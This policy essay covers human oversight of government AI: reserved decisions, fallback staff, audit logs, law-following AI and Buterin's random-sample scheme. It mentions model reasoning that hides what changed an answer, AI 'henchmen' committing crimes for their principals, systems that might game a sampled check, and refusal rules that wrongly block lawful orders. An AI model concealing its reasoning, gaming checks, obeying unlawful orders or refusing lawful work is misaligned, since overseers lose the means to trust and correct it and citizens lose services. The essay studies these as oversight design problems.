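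People review a machine's work poorly when they lack time or independent information, so a long list of decisions reserved for humans could easily become a formality. An official who works 1,800 hours a year can give two hours each to 900 decisions, or 90 seconds each to 72,000. A short list that covers the choice of objectives, the use of force and anything hard to reverse would probably protect people better than a long one that covers every rebate claim. Humans should also decide any changes to the list.

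### A named official and a working fallback

Fallback capacity is the staff, skills, records and authority an institution would need to do the work without the AI tool. Keeping this capacity is part of control, one of the five CRAFT principles that Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026. The other four are rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency.

Rigour means treating a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources. Accountability means a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to, and cannot pass that responsibility to the model. Fairness requires staff to ask whose views the model has left out and to look for them elsewhere. Transparency means staff disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it supplied substance than when it corrected grammar. Fourie and colleagues follow this last principle themselves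 by disclosing that a language model produced the first draft of their summary table.

The accountability principle addresses a common problem in which the official blames the software, the supplier blames the data and nobody has to fix anything. It can fail if the department names a junior clerk who had no say in buying the tool and no time to check it. Fourie and colleagues partly anticipate this when they write that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. The named person should probably be senior enough to switch the tool off.

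A fallback that exists only as a plan can also fail without anyone noticing. Canada's directive requires contingency plans or backup systems for its higher-impact systems, but a plan can list analysts who left two years ago. If the grants department with 20 analysts and 2,000 applications a week switched off its tool for one week each year, it would find out whether the analysts could handle the 1,000 cases expected of them. About 1,000 families would have to wait during each test.

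A gentler method is to have analysts decide a random 5% of applications throughout the year without seeing the tool's answers, which is 100 cases a week, or five for each analyst. This keeps them in practice and lets the department regularly compare their decisions with the tool's, which would reveal a change in the tool's behaviour within weeks. Five cases a week may be too few to keep an analyst fast, so the department would still need an occasional full test. Fourie and colleagues' principles are sensible but have not been tested in a trial, so a department that adopted them would not know in advance how much capacity they preserve.

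### Records, audits and AI for the overseers

Someone outside the department must also be able to find out what its AI tools did. According to Forethought, the companies that supply AI often can't, because government contracts commonly bar them from keeping data. Legislatures often lack the access or the expertise, and much military and intelligence work is secret.

Forethought proposes that American agencies log all their AI use and that the law treat those logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or the court that oversees intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, would get more staff to examine AI in those areas.

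The flagging is necessary because there are too many logs for auditors to read. If 10,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day, the agency produces 200,000 logs. An auditor who reads one a minute for seven hours can read 420, or about 0.2% of the total. If software flagged the most suspicious 1%, five auditors could read all 2,000 in a day. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. The point about records is right, but the experiments with hinted answers showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer.

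The EU's AI Act will soon require something similar. Organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, although most public bodies have until December 2027 to comply because the high-risk rules were postponed. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, deletes prompts after seven days.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. This shows that outside auditors can evaluate government algorithms when they have access, though these algorithms were simpler than today's language models. Auditors need independence as much as access. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

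Auditing can become a formality even when nobody interferes with it. *The Compliance Paradox* reports Michael Power's observation that organisations increasingly judged themselves by whether they could prove they had followed approved processes, rather than by results. An agency could keep perfect logs, pass every audit and still refuse families it should have approved. Officials who know auditors will read their prompts may also learn to write neutral ones and discuss what they really want off the record.

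Forethought also wants legislatures and courts to use more AI. It suggests providing training and tools made for their work, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that Congress closed in 1995. Schneier and Sanders give a good reason for this when they say AI strengthens whoever uses it, whether judge, legislator or agency. If only the executive has strong AI, legislatures and courts fall behind. According to Forethought, a recent executive order already gives parts of the US government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

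Several parliaments have adopted AI tools, mostly to sort amendments and check drafts. These tools save clerks time but don't help members find out what a ministry's software is doing. Tools for overseeing that software would need access to the ministry's logs, and a parliament that relied on the same supplier as the ministry might miss the same mistakes the ministry does.

### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

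In August 2026, the magazine Pax Machina published an exchange about whether better tools would make agencies more accountable. Caputo, who drew the five lessons from administrative law, had argued in an essay there that bureaucracy will probably survive powerful AI and may even grow. He defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale" and expects AI to improve all four functions. He also thinks AI could make an agency's reasoning easier to examine.

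Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used. Broughel argues that the public mostly sees formalities while officials make the decisions elsewhere. He says Caputo has described what an agency can produce but not what its officials want. In his view, if AI makes agencies more capable without changing their incentives, they will do more of what they already do and justify it better. Caputo reports the charge that agencies might use AI to create "scrutability theater".

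Broughel also expects AI to degrade the information that agencies receive. He cites a GAO survey of 52 programme offices, almost all of which reported that public comments had led to some substantive changes in final rules. But officials can learn less about who wrote a detailed comment, or a letter to a council, once AI can write it.

Broughel compares the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Likewise, an agency that can't tell informed comments from imitations may discount them all, and informed people would then stop writing. Broughel acknowledges that large companies dominated the old process and sometimes buried agencies in technical material. He also notes that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet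 rules were fabricated, before language models made such comments almost free to produce.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that more capable agencies may not be more accountable and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could also change the incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. An official who expects an outside system to check every claim in a 300-page rule has more reason to get them right.

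Caputo's answer works for errors visible in the text, such as a wrong calculation or an ignored alternative. It works much less well if the stated reason is false. Internal records, not a closer reading of the official explanation, exposed the Commerce Department's pretext for its census question. Outside AI would therefore help most if overseers also had the prompts, drafts and messages from before the decision, which they can get only through the law. Broughel seems right that the reform has to accompany the technology.

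Researchers could test part of this disagreement by asking experienced officials to write rule explanations with AI help, half of them after weighing the evidence and half after receiving a fixed conclusion to defend. If AI reviewers could tell the two kinds of explanation apart from the published text alone, Caputo's hope would look much more realistic. If they could do so only with the prompts, the case for public logs would be stronger.

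### AI that obeys the law

Law-following AI is meant to prevent misuse, whereas the proposals so far mostly help people catch it afterward. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their principals tell them to. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that would be loyal to their principals and willing to commit crimes for them.

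This would partly replace the check provided by soldiers and officials who now refuse or delay unlawful orders. Forethought, which supports the idea, notes that making AI do what its users want doesn't solve this problem, since an AI system that loyally served someone staging a coup would be a catastrophe. It also lists open questions about the proposal, including which laws the systems should follow, in what settings, and how a system should judge whether an action would probably break one.

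A refusal rule can also produce many false alarms. Suppose officials give a system 10,000 lawful orders and 10 unlawful ones, and it refuses 1% of the lawful orders and 90% of the unlawful ones. It would refuse 100 lawful orders and nine unlawful ones, so about 92% of its refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon demand a way to override it, which they could also use to force through the nine unlawful orders. The system could instead send refused orders to a judge or an independent lawyer, who would have only 109 to read.

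The greatest difficulty may be deciding whose interpretation of the law the system should follow. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memos that approved waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. The department later withdrew the memos. A system trained to accept the government's legal opinions would have had no legal basis for refusing to help. A system that followed court rulings would be harder to manipulate, but courts may not have ruled on a new situation. A system that relied on its own interpretation would have considerable power that nobody had voted to give it.

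A US executive order already requires AI systems bought by the government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and Forethought would like Congress to put improved versions of these requirements into law. Requiring the systems to follow the law would go further, but Forethought thinks existing methods for measuring qualities such as lawfulness are insufficient. An agency that bought a "law-following" model today might have little evidence beyond the supplier's claim. Testing could start with whether models refuse a few plainly unlawful acts, such as blocking a parliament from voting.

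### Several suppliers and expiry dates

Buying from several suppliers protects an institution if one of them withdraws, as the Pentagon found when it had to replace Claude. But an agency could have contracts with three companies that all rely on the same model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* predicts that AI will become part of how companies build and run every product, and gives the hypothetical example of Claude writing the code for cloud services that the Pentagon buys from Amazon. An agency also can't tell from its contracts whether it could switch suppliers, so it would help to test this by regularly giving each one some of the real work.

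An expiry date makes a legislature decide again whether to delegate. Without one, an arrangement can last for years because nobody acts to end it. Forethought wants such dates as one of the safeguards in any government-run AI project. *Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents* (Linford, 2026) describes a draft plan that would let AI agents run companies for a 30-month trial period. Delaware has not yet adopted the plan, and it covers companies rather than public authorities, but a government could use a similar time limit.

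An expiry date gives legislators a chance to reconsider a power, but they need to know how it is being used. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed in 2001, had an expiry date, and Congress extended it several times while the National Security Agency secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. For years, most members did not know enough about the programme to use these votes to stop it. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and when the section next expired, in June 2015, Congress replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection. When a delegation of authority to AI is due to expire, an audit should therefore be published before the vote on renewing it.

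The renewal date also has to come while refusing is still practical. In the grants department that lost four of its 40 analysts each year, 32 would remain after two years. Even at 80% of their old speed, they could handle 1,280 of the 2,000 weekly cases without the AI. After seven years, the remaining 12 could handle 480. The council could vote against renewal in either year, but in the seventh it would probably renew regardless of what the audit found.

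### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a way for people to direct far more decisions than they could review. In a February 2025 post, he described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. Under his proposal, many AI systems compete to answer every question, and anyone can enter one. People carefully answer a small random sample of the questions, and the systems whose answers come closest to theirs have the most influence over the rest.

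In the rebate office, several AI systems might each rule on all 10,000 claims. The city would then draw 300 claims at random, and clerks would spend 15 minutes on each without seeing the systems' decisions. That takes 75 hours, compared with 250 hours for a 90-second look at every claim. Because the systems must submit their answers before the draw, none can perform well only on the claims that clerks will check. If one system matches the clerks on 96% of the sample and another on 88%, the city has good evidence for preferring the first. The city could also switch to another system the next month, so it would depend less on any one supplier.

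Checking a random sample of 300 of the 10,000 claims deals with the lack of time that makes ordinary review so weak, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. If 20 of the 10,000 claims come from people who use dialysis machines at home, there is about a 55% chance (0.998 to the power of 300) that the sample includes none of them. A system could then wrongly refuse all 20 and still get the better score on the sample. The city could deliberately add some unusual cases to the sample and keep a fast appeal for people whose claims aren't in it.

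The scheme also rewards systems for agreeing with the clerks, whether or not the clerks are right. If the clerks distrust claims from one neighbourhood, the winning system will probably copy them and apply their prejudice to thousands of families. The scheme would become a formality if busy clerks asked a chatbot to answer the sample, because the systems would then be judged against an AI's answers. It also suits rebate claims better than water tariffs. A city has thousands of claims to sample from but only one tariff to choose, and the people choosing it can't know the right answer until years later.

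A version of the scheme is already in use outside government. Gitcoin's *AI Agents and Public Goods* describes the launch of Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum relies on. Human jurors compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more, and models compete to predict the full set of weights used to divide the money. This is a useful test of whether the mechanism works at all. It would be a weaker guide to using the mechanism for public benefits, where an error could leave someone without a home.

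Buterin has since applied the idea to voting. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he calls "AI becomes the government" a dystopian path, but wants to help members of online organisations who can't study thousands of proposals. Each member would have a private AI agent, trained on their writing and stated values, that would vote on routine matters and refer important or unclear ones back to them. He thinks this would be better than delegating votes to representatives, which concentrates power in a few hands.

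*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* discusses a proposal it dates to February 2026. It agrees that turnout is low and power is concentrated, but favours returning the vote to people and using cryptography to keep it secret. Secrecy would help a tenant who fears her landlord, but it wouldn't give her time to read a thousand proposals. An AI agent that votes for her might save her that time, provided it recognises which decisions she would want to make herself. She could check the agent by voting on a few randomly chosen proposals before seeing how it had voted, and take her vote back if they disagreed too often.
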